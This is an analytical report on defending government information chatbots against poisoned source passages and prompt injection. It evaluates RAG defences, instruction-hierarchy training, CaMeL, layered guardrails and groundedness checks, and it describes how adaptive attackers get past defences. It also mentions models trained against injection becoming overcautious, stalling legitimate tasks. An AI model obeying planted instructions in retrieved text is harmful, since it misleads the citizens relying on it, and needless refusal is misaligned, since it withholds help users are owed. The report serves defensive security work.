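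RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an ordinary system. If GOV.UK Chat's average response time of 10.7 seconds grew by the same factor, the average wait would be 12 to 39 seconds.

### Later versions of the idea

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also starts with a separate answer from each passage. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the software selects the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two groups are the same size, it chooses the one with higher-ranked passages. The main model then reads the selected passages together, which preserves more detail than a list of keywords.

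In tests with GPT-4o-mini, ReliabilityRAG avoided most of the accuracy loss seen with RobustRAG. For written biographies with no attack, the ordinary system scored 81 out of 100, RobustRAG 61 and ReliabilityRAG 80. On short news questions with an instruction planted in the top-ranked passage, the ordinary system answered 49% correctly, RobustRAG 68% and ReliabilityRAG 70%.

ReliabilityRAG's guarantee holds only if the attacker has corrupted no more than a fifth of the passages and the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes. With eight genuine passages out of ten, the checker's rate of wrongly reporting a contradiction between two genuine answers must be below about 6%, and this limit becomes stricter as the number of passages grows. The guarantee is also only approximate for small numbers of passages. In public information, genuine pages contradict each other when one is out of date,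 and the method counts this as an error by the checker.

Preferring higher-ranked passages makes sense for web search, because search companies have spent decades fighting attempts to manipulate their rankings. It helps less when a system searches a closed collection and ranks chunks by meaning, because a page ranks just as high after an insider alters it as it did before.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) takes a faster approach. It forms many small groups from the retrieved passages, compares the groups' embeddings, and gives the model an average taken from a group close to most of the others. In tests with Mistral 7B where a fifth of the passages were planted, attacks succeeded 1% to 3% of the time, compared with 9% to 24% for RobustRAG, and answers took about 6 seconds instead of 26. RobustRAG still answered more questions correctly with that model. PRA-RAG's guarantee limits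 how far planted passages can shift the average embedding, but does not cover the answer. This is a serious weakness for official figures, because a false figure hardly changes an embedding.

### Why a changed figure barely moves an embedding

Many embedding models compute a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in a passage and then take the average. For a passage with n tokens and vectors h₁ to hₙ, the embedding is

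e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

Suppose someone changes a figure that takes up t of those tokens, and the vectors for the other tokens stay the same. The unchanged vectors cancel out when we subtract the old embedding from the new one, e′, leaving

e′ − e = (1/n) × Σ (h′ⱼ − hⱼ)

where the sum covers only the t changed tokens. If no token's vector moves by more than a distance B, then

‖e′ − e‖ ≤ (t/n) × B

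Changing one token in a 200-token passage moves the embedding by at most 1/200 of B, regardless of the size of the change in dollars. "15" and "65" are just different tokens, so raising a deduction by $50,000 won't necessarily move the embedding any further than raising it by $1,000.

Patil presents this as a theorem about any model that pools token vectors, but it simplifies how these models work. In modern models, each token's vector depends on the surrounding text, so changing a figure also slightly changes the other vectors. Some models don't average the vectors. The formula explains well why figures have little effect, but the size of the effect has to be measured.

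Patil used two embedding models to compare 174 pairs of passages that differed in a figure. The average cosine similarity was 0.9989 for one model and 0.9979 for the other, out of a maximum of 1. Raising one deduction from $22,500 to $72,500 gave a similarity of 0.9998.

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, reached a similar conclusion with 13 models, including one of the two that Patil used. They wrote questions such as who owns more than 15% of a company, and gave each model two answers that differed only in the figure, such as 20% and 5%. The embedding of the right answer was closer to the question only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For four-digit whole numbers, the models did no better than guessing. This task is harder than noticing that two figures differ, because the model must also represent which is larger. The best model also reached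 74% on simple decimals such as 0.8. Still, the result is strong evidence that embeddings are a poor way to check a benefit rate or a tax threshold.

### How RAGShield checks a figure

Patil designed RAGShield for government documents, to defend against an insider who can publish under a valid signature. It checks signatures first, then extracts the figures from each passage and compares them directly instead of relying on embeddings.

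Suppose an insider adds a document that gives the standard deduction for a single person as $15,500 instead of $15,000:

1. The software finds the dollar amount by matching patterns in the text. It uses 120 patterns to identify what an amount refers to and 16 to identify whom it applies to, such as single or married taxpayers. If a sentence doesn't name the subject, the software takes it from a nearby sentence.
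2. It stores the result as a claim: standard deduction, single filer, 15,500, US dollars.
3. It looks up the same deduction in a register of claims from other documents, and finds three sources that all give $15,000.
4. None of the three agrees with $15,500, so it marks the new claim as suspicious. It blocks the passage and gives the model a trusted passage with the $15,000 figure.

RAGShield marks a claim as verified if at least two other sources cover it and more than 80% of them agree with it, and as disputed if only some do. If just one other source covers the claim and gives a different amount, RAGShield marks it as suspicious. If no other source covers it, RAGShield marks it as unverified and lets the passage through.

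RAGShield also keeps a calendar of when official figures normally change. The IRS, for example, announces new tax amounts in October or November, and they take effect on 1 January. The software flags any change outside the expected period. Patil estimates that all these checks add about 8 milliseconds per question.

For the main test, Patil took 2,742 passages from five IRS publications and found 86 claims that appeared in at least two passages. Patil then made five altered versions of each claim by adding $1, $100, $500 or $1,000 to the amount, or by lowering it about 3% to imitate the previous year's figure. RAGShield detected all 430 altered claims, while a filter based on embeddings detected 79.

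### How much the RAGShield result proves

The result comes from a preprint by a single author, and the test was favourable to RAGShield. Patil tested only 86 of the register's 199 different claims (43%). The rest didn't appear in a second passage to check them against. If an insider altered one of those, RAGShield would have nothing to compare it with, and only the calendar might reveal the change.

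The reference values also came from the same IRS publications as the altered passages. The register therefore held the original figure each time, and any difference was enough to raise an alarm. The test shows that RAGShield can find and match amounts in IRS text, but not that it can determine whether the original figure was right. In a smaller test, it detected only 83.3% of altered figures when all three sources were correct and 45.8% when all three were false.

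The published confidence interval for the share of missed attacks, 0% to 1%, is too narrow because it assumes the 430 attacks are independent. They are actually five versions of each of 86 claims. If the five versions of a claim tend to succeed or fail together, the upper limit is closer to 3.5% (3 divided by 86).

The evidence on false alarms has a bigger gap. Patil measured false alarms on 100 general passages with no government figures, and RAGShield raised none because it had nothing to check. A program that rejected every passage with a government figure would also have detected all 430 attacks and raised no false alarms on those 100 passages. A useful test would include many correct figures that differ for good reasons, such as the deductions for single and married people, or for 2025 and 2026.

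It is uncertain how well RAGShield can tell such figures apart. It linked 99.8% of the amounts in the IRS text to a subject, but that percentage does not measure how many of the links were correct. On 12 passages with known answers, it found all 25 claims and five extra ones. In another test, it failed to extract some altered figures.

The method can also block correct information, as the standard deduction shows. A page that gave the new amount of $15,750 in July 2025 would have disagreed with older sources and changed outside the calendar. RAGShield would have flagged it for both reasons and replaced it with a passage that said $15,000, unless somebody had updated the register first. Patil's test of the whole system also counts $15,000 as the correct answer, although the law had raised the amount for 2025.

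That test had only eight questions and used TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters and is very small by current standards. The model repeated the altered figure every time without RAGShield, but when RAGShield was added, seven of its eight answers matched the expected figures. The test doesn't show whether a larger model would have noticed a conflict between passages or repeated the false figure just as readily.

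Patil also reports a "sensitivity gap" of 1,459, which sounds more precise than it is. The paper defines the gap as the change in a figure divided by the change in its embedding, so the same change would give a gap 100 times larger in cents than in dollars. Elsewhere, it treats the gap as a ratio of percentages, which makes the units irrelevant, but the result still depends on how the change in the embedding is measured. The theorem uses the distance between the two embeddings, while the tables use 1 minus their cosine similarity. When a figure rose 3.3%, from $15,000 to $15,500, the similarity was 0.9997. The gap is then about 110 with the tables' measure but only about 1.4 with distance, if the embeddings have length 1.

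Despite these limitations, comparing figures directly is clearly better than comparing embeddings when the figure is what matters. An agency could reasonably use a tool like RAGShield to flag figures for staff to check. It should not yet let the tool replace passages automatically, because the false alarm rate on real government guidance is unknown.

### One website or thousands

Most of these checks are easier in a closed collection. GOV.UK Chat takes its pages from one publishing system, so the Government Digital Service can apply the same document types and version checks to all of them. But a closed collection covers less, so people with a question about something like a council's local grant have to look elsewhere.

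America.gov covers far more, but checking each of its roughly 29,000 websites for one hour a year would take about 17 full-time staff. The list also needs regular updates because sites close, move and change owners. Robles (2026) reports in *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* that the president's executive order requires agencies to connect many of their services to America.gov, so the work will probably grow.

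A larger list also gives intruders more chances. Suppose each site had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a break-in each year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one break-in among 29,000 sites would be about 94%. An operator could limit the damage by using each site only for questions about its own office's work. A break-in at a small office's website would then not affect answers about passports, which would come only from the State Department. Somebody would have to decide which site is responsible for each subject, and some questions would involve several sites.

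One advantage of a wide collection is that more pages may state the same fact. This helps methods that compare sources, such as RobustRAG and RAGShield, but only if the pages are independent and up to date. If 20 offices copied last year's passport fee and only the State Department has updated its page, a majority vote would pick the outdated fee. For official figures, an agency should therefore prioritize the page of the department that sets the figure over any number of copies, and protect that page especially well.

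## Keeping instructions apart from data and limiting what the system can do

Checks on source documents will miss some planted instructions, so an operator also needs defences for when the model reads one. Some defences are designed to make the model ignore the instruction. Because it will sometimes follow one anyway, others restrict what the system can do as a result.

### Marking retrieved text as data

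The easiest defence is to show the model which part of its context is data. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes two ways to do this. In delimiting, the software puts a special symbol before and after the document, and the operator instructs the model not to obey anything in between. In datamarking, the software repeats a marker throughout the document. Because the software marks the whole directory entry, it doesn't have to find the nursery owner's hidden sentence.

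Google tested a version of this defense that inserts a marker every eight characters in emails. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that this mostly preserved the quality of summaries. The markers worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted instruction, so the benefit may not carry over to a model that splits text into tokens differently.

Newer results are discouraging. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) compares several defences on AgentDojo, a standard test in which an agent handles office work, bank payments, travel bookings and workplace chat. The table shows the results for Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google.

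| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% |
| Repeating the user's task after the retrieved text | 83.5% | 64.4% | 34.1% |
| Marking retrieved text | 80.4% | 55.8% | 43.9% |
| Classifier (PromptGuard 2) | 84.5% | 42.9% | 16.1% |
| Training (SecAlign++) | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% |
| Training (RAISED) | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% |

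Neither marking the text nor repeating the task is enough on its own. Marking the text did not help Gemma at all, and it barely changed the attack success rate for a second model, Nemotron (11.7% to 11.4%). Repeating the task cut Nemotron's rate to 6.3%, but it also lowered Gemma's score on a tool-use test without attacks from 57 to 33.

### Training models to rank instructions

AI companies also train models to give some instructions priority over others. OpenAI's ranking puts its own rules first, then those of the developer who built the service, then the user's requests, and finally text from tools, such as a retrieved web page. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking by starting with every possible response and working down the list. If Bᵢ₋₁ is the set of responses still allowed and Cᵢ is the set that satisfies the next instruction, then

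Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

The model therefore ignores a lower-ranked instruction only if it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. Read literally, this rule could let the model follow an instruction in a web page to recommend a particular nursery, because that instruction may not conflict with anything the operator or the parent wrote. The operator should state explicitly that instructions in retrieved documents have no authority.

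Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini on simple rules that a program can check, such as never revealing a password. A second model wrote messages that conflicted with each rule and revised them against the latest version of GPT-5 Mini. After training, GPT-5 Mini resisted 100% of the planted instructions in a fixed internal test, up from 44%. Its science and maths scores held steady, but its win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary conversation fell from 71% to 66%.

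Training a model to resist injections can also make it too suspicious. Dhouib and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to change a password without further help. The agent needs a verification code, which it can get with its tools. The original model gets the code and finishes the job, while the trained model stops and asks the user for it. This matters for public services because official guidance consists largely of instructions, such as which form to send and where.

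Dhouib and colleagues propose a training method, RAISED, to avoid this problem. A copy of the model is trained on documents with planted instructions to predict the same next tokens as the original model does when those instructions are absent. The copy is also trained on tasks that require following genuine guidance in a document. On a harder test with such guidance, SecAlign++ reduced the share of tasks Gemma completed from 61.7% to 45.6%, while RAISED reduced it to 60.0%.

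Some leading commercial models already resist prompt injection very well. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample, the true attack success rate could still be about 2.3% (3 divided by 129). Claude Fable 5.1 did worse in its own browser test without added defences, so one model's result is weak evidence of how another will perform.

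### Screening questions and documents

A classifier is a separate model that checks text for attacks. GOV.UK Chat's jailbreak check is one, but it covers only the user's question. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* also describes checks on the model's answer, but none on retrieved pages. If a parent asks about childcare and the search returns a page with a planted instruction, a better check on the question would not help, because the question contains no attack.

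To close this gap, an operator could use a classifier to screen each chunk as it enters the collection. This would not slow down answers, whereas an assistant that searches the open web has to screen pages while the user waits. But even a low false alarm rate would create work. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of GOV.UK Chat's 700,000 chunks, staff would have about 700 to review. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) consider the risk low when only an organisation's own staff write the documents, but they still see a case for screening a collection too large to check by hand.

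In the AgentDojo test, the classifier PromptGuard 2 cut the attack success rate from 39.5% to 16.1% without affecting ordinary tasks. But the share of tasks Gemma completed under attack fell from 64.0% to 42.9%, probably because blocking a document also removes the genuine information in it. A parent might then avoid the nursery owner's false recommendation but also lose the directory entry.

### What happens when attackers adapt

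Most of these figures come from fixed tests, in which nobody tailored the attacks to the defence. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites a study by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who adapted to the defence they faced got past twelve recent defences, including spotlighting. According to *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026), the attack success rates originally reported for most of the twelve were near zero, and the adaptive attacks pushed them above 90%.

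Guo and colleagues also tested their trained model against adaptive attackers. They recruited 127 people and offered bounties, usually $510 shared among everyone who broke a given combination of model and task type. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5 Mini and 11.7% against the trained version. The trained version had a perfect score on the fixed test, but the two tests used different tasks, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap.

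The trained model's result is equivalent to 0.4% per attempt, because the attackers tried about 52 times per task. The per-task figure is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying.

The attack success rate from a fixed test is a reasonable guide to how often crude instructions copied from elsewhere on the web will work, but for a determined attacker it is better treated as a minimum. A 12% success rate for paid attackers who could revise their attacks may even be more reassuring than a 0% rate for a list of old attacks. Operators also have to repeat the tests after changing models because, according to *AI Insights*, safeguards rarely transfer fully between versions or suppliers.

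### Designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions

Because any model may sometimes follow a planted instruction, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend designing the system so that doing so can't trigger a harmful action. The best-known such design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It divides the work between two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software.

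Suppose a claimant uploads a letter and asks a benefits assistant to add the deadline to their calendar:

1. A planning model sees the request and the available tools, but not the letter. It writes a short program to read the letter, find the date and create a calendar entry.
2. The interpreter runs the program and opens the letter.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the letter and returns the date. The interpreter stores the date with a label that records where it came from.
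4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against the operator's policies. For example, a policy might let text from the letter go into the claimant's own calendar but not into an email to a stranger.

If the letter contains a hidden instruction to forward the claimant's file, the second model may try to follow it. But that model cannot send anything, and the program has no step that sends the file. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the injection can only change the value the second model returns.

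*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on teams of agents, where one agent assigns work to others. CaMeL cut the average attack success rate across five models from 12.9% to 0.2%, even with the policies in step 4 switched off. In the few attacks that still succeeded, one agent had copied text from an untrusted source into its instructions to another, which then treated the text as trusted. Passing such text through a separate channel stopped these attacks too.

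CaMeL substantially reduces the useful work a system can do. On a separate set of industrial tasks, it lowered the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One reason is that the planning model must write its program before the system reads the data, which is difficult when the next step depends on what a document contains.

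Without CaMeL, attacks in the fixed test succeeded 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, so for those two models the added protection looks too small to justify CaMeL's drawbacks. Most of the average improvement came from two older models. But Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the zero for GPT-5.5 may reflect only the attacks they tried. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so it also covers attacks that haven't been written yet.

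Simpler designs suit narrower services. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a chatbot that only chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as sending a customer a link to their last order. It never reads the results of those actions, so it is immune to instructions in documents, but it also can't explain a rule.

Another of their designs processes each document separately and allows only a restricted result, such as a number or a yes or no. A consultation tool could use it to match responses to an approved list of themes. An instruction planted in one response could then put that response under the wrong theme, but could not affect anyone else's. The design would not work for identifying the themes, because that requires the model to compare responses and describe them in its own words.

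### A false sentence needs no action

These designs can prevent an unauthorised payment or a leaked file, but they do much less to protect the accuracy of an answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that emails a user's schedule to their boss. An instruction planted in the calendar can alter the schedule in the email but not who receives it.

A public-information chatbot's main output is its answer, and CaMeL would not necessarily stop planted text from changing it. In a childcare chatbot run by CaMeL, the program would search the guidance, have the second model write an answer from it, and show that answer to the parent. If a planted sentence changed the income limit in the answer, every step would still run as planned without breaking any policy. GOV.UK Chat already has no tools that an attacker could misuse, so CaMeL would add little.

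Restricting the second model to returning a date or a number limits the damage, since it could not return a fraudster's web link, but a wrong date would still be accepted. A false value can also change what the program does. For example, if the program starts an application only when income is below the limit, a false limit could stop an eligible parent from applying. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and CaMeL does not prevent it.

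### CivicShield and the case for layers

Since every defence misses something, a natural response is to use several. CivicShield is Patil's proposal for doing this in government chatbots. Its seven layers are:

1. strict access controls and signed operator instructions
2. a filter for known attack patterns
3. a check on the meaning of each message
4. a risk score that builds up over the conversation
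5. a detector for unusual conversations
6. a comparison of answers from several models
7. human review

Patil simulated only layers 2 to 5 of CivicShield, using 716 attacks and 720 harmless prompts and conversations. Every attack was a user's message, so the simulation did not test planted pages, a threat the proposal lists. Of the 716 attacks, 516 came from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two public collections of harmful requests on subjects such as hacking and harassment. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about whether CivicShield would stop someone from corrupting an answer about benefits.

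The four layers flagged 72.9% of the attacks but blocked only 29.3%. The other flagged messages would go on to the model, with extra checks from layers that Patil did not simulate. The system did best against attacks that build up gradually over a conversation, blocking all 70, though Patil had written these for the test.

CivicShield wrongly blocked 2.9% of the harmless material overall. All of these errors were among the 150 multi-turn conversations about government services, where the rate was 14%. The rate might be lower in practice, because Patil deliberately included security-related wording in 40% of those conversations. Even so, 14% is far too high, since these conversations are the part of the test most like the chatbot's real work.

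#### Whether the failure rates multiply

Patil argues that an attack has to get past every layer, so the chances of failure multiply. For a gradual attack that faces layers 3, 4, 5 and 7, the calculation is

0.30 × 0.15 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.00045, or 0.045%

Patil estimated these rates from the literature and did not measure them. The multiplication also works only if the layers fail independently. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the second layer misses 10% of the attacks that get past the first, and together they miss 1%. If the same attacks fool both layers, they miss 10% together, and the second layer adds nothing. For two layers with the same miss rate p, and a correlation ρ between their failures, the chance that both miss is

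p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

With p = 10% and ρ = 0.5, this is 5.5%, more than five times the figure for independent layers.

The human layer in Patil's calculation is not independent of the automatic layers. Its 5% miss rate depends on reviewers catching most flagged attacks, but an attack that the automatic layers miss may never be flagged for review. Without the human layer, the combined miss rate is 0.9%, which is 20 times higher.

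Patil's own simulation is a better test. On HarmBench, layer 3 missed 121 of 416 attacks. Layer 5 caught 16.8% of all attacks, so if the two layers failed independently, it should have caught about 20 of those 121. All the other layers together caught only one of them, raising detection from 70.9% to 71.2%. This overlap is unsurprising because layer 5 relies partly on the same measure of suspicious meaning as layer 3. On JailbreakBench, the other layers added nothing to layer 3's 47% detection rate.

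Patil acknowledges that layers can fail together and gives a range of combined rates, up to 8.2% when the correlation is high. These rates do not match the paper's own equation. At a correlation of 0.5, the equation gives about 1.2% but the table gives 3.5%, and neither figure was measured.

Layers can still help. When Guo and colleagues added a second check on their trained model's responses, paid attackers succeeded on 7.1% of tasks instead of 11.7%. That is about 19 successes instead of 31, so chance could explain part of the difference. Extra layers also cause more false alarms. Patil estimates that seven layers that could each block a message would together block 7.8% of legitimate messages, so some of CivicShield's layers only flag messages.

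A second layer of defense is most useful when it fails for a different reason than the first. Two models that check wording may both miss the same cleverly written sentence, but a database that blocks access to other people's records will block it however persuasive the sentence is.

### Permissions for services that can act

This kind of protection matters more once a chatbot can look up personal records or submit forms, as is planned for America.gov. The general rule is least privilege, which means giving the system only the access it needs for the current task.

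| What the service can do | What a planted instruction could cause | Permission to set | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from public guidance | A false or missing statement | Read-only access to the source collection | None |
| Look up personal records | A leak of private details | Only the signed-in user's records, for that session | Before sending details to anyone else |
| Prepare an application | Wrong details in a draft | Changes to the draft only | User checks the draft |
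| Submit an application or change a claim | A false application, or a payment sent elsewhere | One type of change to one claim | User approves the exact contents |

The database or other ordinary software should enforce these permissions, because a model that has followed a planted instruction can't be trusted to limit itself. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend giving an assistant the same access as the person it is helping, which prevents an attacker from using it to open a stranger's file. But a person's own file may contain text from other people, such as a letter from a landlord, so an assistant that needs only a payment date should receive only that field.

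Security also depends on when a system withdraws the model's permissions. Suppose that by the time the model first reads untrusted text, the system has withdrawn every tool a planted instruction could use, and that it never restores them. Dongol proves that planted instructions then cannot leak anything an attacker couldn't learn from the same system with a model that never follows such instructions. The proof assumes, among other things, that each planted instruction can trigger only one action. If the system withdraws the tools later, the model may already have acted on a planted instruction.

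But some tasks need a tool after the model has read outside text. For example, an assistant may have to read a landlord's letter before it submits a housing claim. In such cases the user can approve the action, but a broad approval can be misused. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply to an email, but the system records only permission to send one message. A planted instruction makes the system use that permission to send private data, and the real reply never goes out. If the user instead approves the exact contents, the system can send only that reply.

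For a benefit claim, the confirmation screen should show the actual name, amount and bank account that the system will submit. Ordinary software should fill in these details, because a summary written by the model could repeat an attacker's version of them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that checking details is harder by voice than on a screen. Asking for confirmation at every step would teach people to click without reading, so the service should ask only before steps that are hard to undo, such as changing where a payment goes.

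## Checking answers before and after people see them

Some errors will get past the checks on sources and the defences against planted instructions, so operators also review the answers. Software or staff can check an answer before the user sees it. Afterwards, users can follow its links, and staff can review old conversations.

### GOV.UK Chat's output guardrail

In 2024, a red team got GOV.UK Chat to produce answers that its developers did not think they could prevent with better instructions to the model, so the developers decided to check each draft answer as well. *Output guardrails* (2024), the team's record of the decision, compares three designs. A separate model call for each rule would be easier to understand and adjust, but slower and more expensive than a single call that tests the draft against all the rules at once. A specially trained model might be more accurate, but would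 need a large set of examples. The developers chose the single call, which let them meet the deadline for the first pilot, but they recognised that such a complex prompt might fail.

*GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describes the check as it worked in April 2026. The software sends the draft answer to a language model with a set of numbered rules. If the draft breaks none of them, the model returns "False". Otherwise it returns "True" and the numbers of the broken rules, which the software translates into names for the developers. The user receives the answer only if it passes.

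The published examples of what the rules exclude are personal data, advice on anything illegal, and political rhetoric. The Government Digital Service's transparency record also lists unwanted advice, language, tone and "quality". The full list is in a private file.

None of the published rules covers whether GOV.UK supports the facts in the answer. "Quality" might cover this, but the documentation's sample code gives the checker a single piece of text, with no separate place for the retrieved pages, so the checker probably can't compare the answer with its sources. If the chatbot gave a parent the wrong income limit for free childcare in a polite, neutral sentence, this guardrail would probably not block it.

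### Checking an answer against its sources

A groundedness check does compare the answer with the retrieved text. Take the earlier example of a council page that explains how to have an old sofa collected but leaves out the fee. The chatbot answers that the council collects sofas, that residents can book online, and that collection costs £25. A typical check has three steps:

1. A model splits the answer into separate claims, here the collection service, the online booking and the £25 fee.
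2. A model compares each claim with the page. The page supports the first two claims and neither supports nor contradicts the third.
3. The software decides what to do with the answer. It can block it, have the model rewrite it without the unsupported claim, or tell the user that the guidance does not give a fee.

Rewriting an answer usually helps the user most, because it keeps the correct part. But it takes longer, and deleting a sentence that contains an exception can make the remaining sentences misleading.

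Some of the code that the Government Digital Service uses to evaluate groundedness is public. A developer with the username chaecramb (2025), in *Add faithfulness metric*, describes a program that extracts facts from the retrieved text and claims from the answer, then has a model compare them. For each claim, the verdict is "yes", "no" or "don't know". The score is

score = (claims judged "yes" + claims judged "don't know") / all claims

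The invented £25 fee would get a "don't know", because the page does not mention a fee. The answer would score 3/3, even though one of its three claims had no support. If only "yes" counted, it would score 2/3. The program follows the method of DeepEval, an evaluation tool that measures whether an answer contradicts its sources. This is a much weaker test than checking whether the sources support the answer. The code also counts any score of 0.5 or more as a success, so an answer could pass with half its claims contradicted.

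Another weakness is that the program can give a perfect score to an answer it couldn't check, as the sample output from chaecramb shows. In a test on how to apply for a passport, the program extracted ten claims from the answer but received no source text to compare them with. It returned only "don't know" verdicts, yet it scored the answer 1.0 and reported that it "fully aligns with the retrieval context". A colleague later traced the missing text to a bug in the command that runs the test, but the final version of the code still gives a perfect score when it finds no facts in the sources.

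This program is for testing, and nothing in its description suggests that it blocks live answers. In a test, the bug would make the chatbot look better than it is, but in a live service the same rule would release unchecked answers whenever the search for their sources failed. A live check should treat missing sources as a reason to hold the answer back.

### How far to trust the checker

The published code comes with no figure for how often its verdicts match a person's, and an agency would need one before using the code on live answers. Joren and colleagues' encouraging result with Gemini 1.5 Pro came from a different task, judging whether a text contained enough information to answer a question. Researchers have brought automatic scores closer to human judgements by combining several simple measures. An agency should still test the checker on its own guidance, because a checker that performs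 well on news stories may do worse on tax rules.

A checker can also repeat the mistakes of the model that wrote the answer. The pilot's transparency record lists Claude Sonnet 4 as the only language model, used both to write answers and to check them. If a model confuses the prescription rules for England and Wales when it writes an answer, it may confuse them again when it checks the answer. The program that chaecramb describes uses an OpenAI model as the judge, which should reduce this problem. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may still share some errors.

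A groundedness check also can't catch errors in the sources. Because the checker reads the retrieved text, it is exposed to any instructions hidden there, which could include an instruction to approve the answer.

The software also misses omissions, because it checks only the claims an answer contains. In LITRG's winter fuel example, every sentence might pass this check, even though the answer did not make clear that other income counts. The Government Digital Service sensibly assesses completeness separately from groundedness, because an answer can do well on one and badly on the other.

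### What a filter does to 1,000 answers

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 answers and 100 of them are wrong. A check blocks 80 of the wrong ones and 45 of the 900 correct ones. The chatbot then releases 1,000 − 80 − 45 = 875 answers, and 20 of them are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to 20/875 = 2.3%.

These figures are invented, but they show how much the check's results depend on where the errors come from. The second row of the table assumes that 40 of the 100 errors come from official pages that are wrong. The check misses all 40 but still catches 80% of the other 60. In the third row, the chatbot has improved and makes only 20 errors per 1,000 answers, and the check works as well as in the first row.

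| Case | Wrong answers written | Wrong answers blocked | Correct answers blocked | Answers released | Wrong answers released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 80 | 45 | 875 | 20 (2.3%) |
| 40 errors come from wrong pages | 100 | 48 | 45 | 907 | 52 (5.7%) |
| More accurate chatbot | 20 | 16 | 49 | 935 | 4 (0.4%) |

When the collection contains wrong pages, the error rate after checking more than doubles. An agency that tested its checker only on the model's own mistakes would not anticipate this increase.

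In the third row, the more accurate chatbot releases very few wrong answers, but three quarters of the answers the check blocks are correct (49 of 65). As models improve, a check may start to do more harm than good, depending on how serious the remaining errors are.

Blocking answers also reduces the number of people the service helps. GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If an added check blocked 12.5% of those answers, as in the first row, the share would fall to 77%. The developers raised concerns about false alarms in their 2024 design record, because blocking good answers makes the chatbot less useful. They considered missed violations acceptable in a closed pilot, but that reasoning doesn't apply now that the chatbot is open to the public.

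### The added wait

GOV.UK Chat takes an average of 10.7 seconds to answer, including its existing guardrail. In the passport test, the groundedness program's four model calls took 6.3 seconds. Adding them to every answer would raise the average to 17 seconds, an increase of 59%.

A live service could make the program faster by skipping the last call, which only writes an explanation of the score, and by extracting facts and claims at the same time. With both changes, the calls in the passport test would have added about 4.6 seconds. Real pages would take longer, because that test had no source text to read.

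The Government Digital Service found that users were more satisfied when it simulated faster answers. It is considering streaming, which would show the start of an answer while the model writes the rest, but this would require redesigning some guardrails. A check on the whole answer would come too late to stop users from reading a false first sentence. The software could check each sentence before showing it, but a sentence that looks fine alone may be wrong without the exception that should follow. An agency could also reserve the slower check of the whole answer for answers about amounts, deadlines and eligibility rules, where a mistake is most likely to cost someone money.

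### Links to sources

The Government Digital Service reports that GOV.UK Chat's structured prompt format ensures that the model cites the pages it used and does not invent web addresses. A working link can still lead to a page that does not support the answer, so the agency needs to check this separately. Checking is easier if each claim has its own link to the relevant part of a page, because the reader does not have to search a long page for one condition.

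Links seem to make people more careful. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research on how people respond to AI errors. They consider a large experiment by Kim and colleagues the cleanest evidence available. In that experiment, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources. Explanations without sources made people rely more on the answer, whether it was right or wrong. An agency that wants users to notice errors should therefore add links before longer explanations.

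It is much less clear how often people open the links on an official chatbot. Users in the Government Digital Service's research appreciated features that made answers easy to check, but its report on the two pilots gives no figure for how many people checked them. The agency could probably measure this, since the *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice* states that the agency tracks how people use the chatbot. Even people who open a linked page can miss the condition that matters, and so fail to find the error.

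Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* argues that adding links to a chatbot's answers does not make it a search engine. The chatbot has already selected and interpreted the information, so a person can reasonably assume that the important work is done. This seems right, and it is a particular problem for GOV.UK Chat, because people use it to avoid reading several pages of guidance.

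### Warnings

General warnings like GOV.UK Chat's are easy to add, but the evidence that they change behaviour is weak. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. The standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no significant effect on whether the students took its advice.

In another experiment, Bo and colleagues gave 400 people AI advice on logic problems and numerical estimates. They tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced reliance on bad advice in some conditions, but mostly did not help people tell good advice from bad. Some people became more confident after making poor decisions about when to trust the advice.

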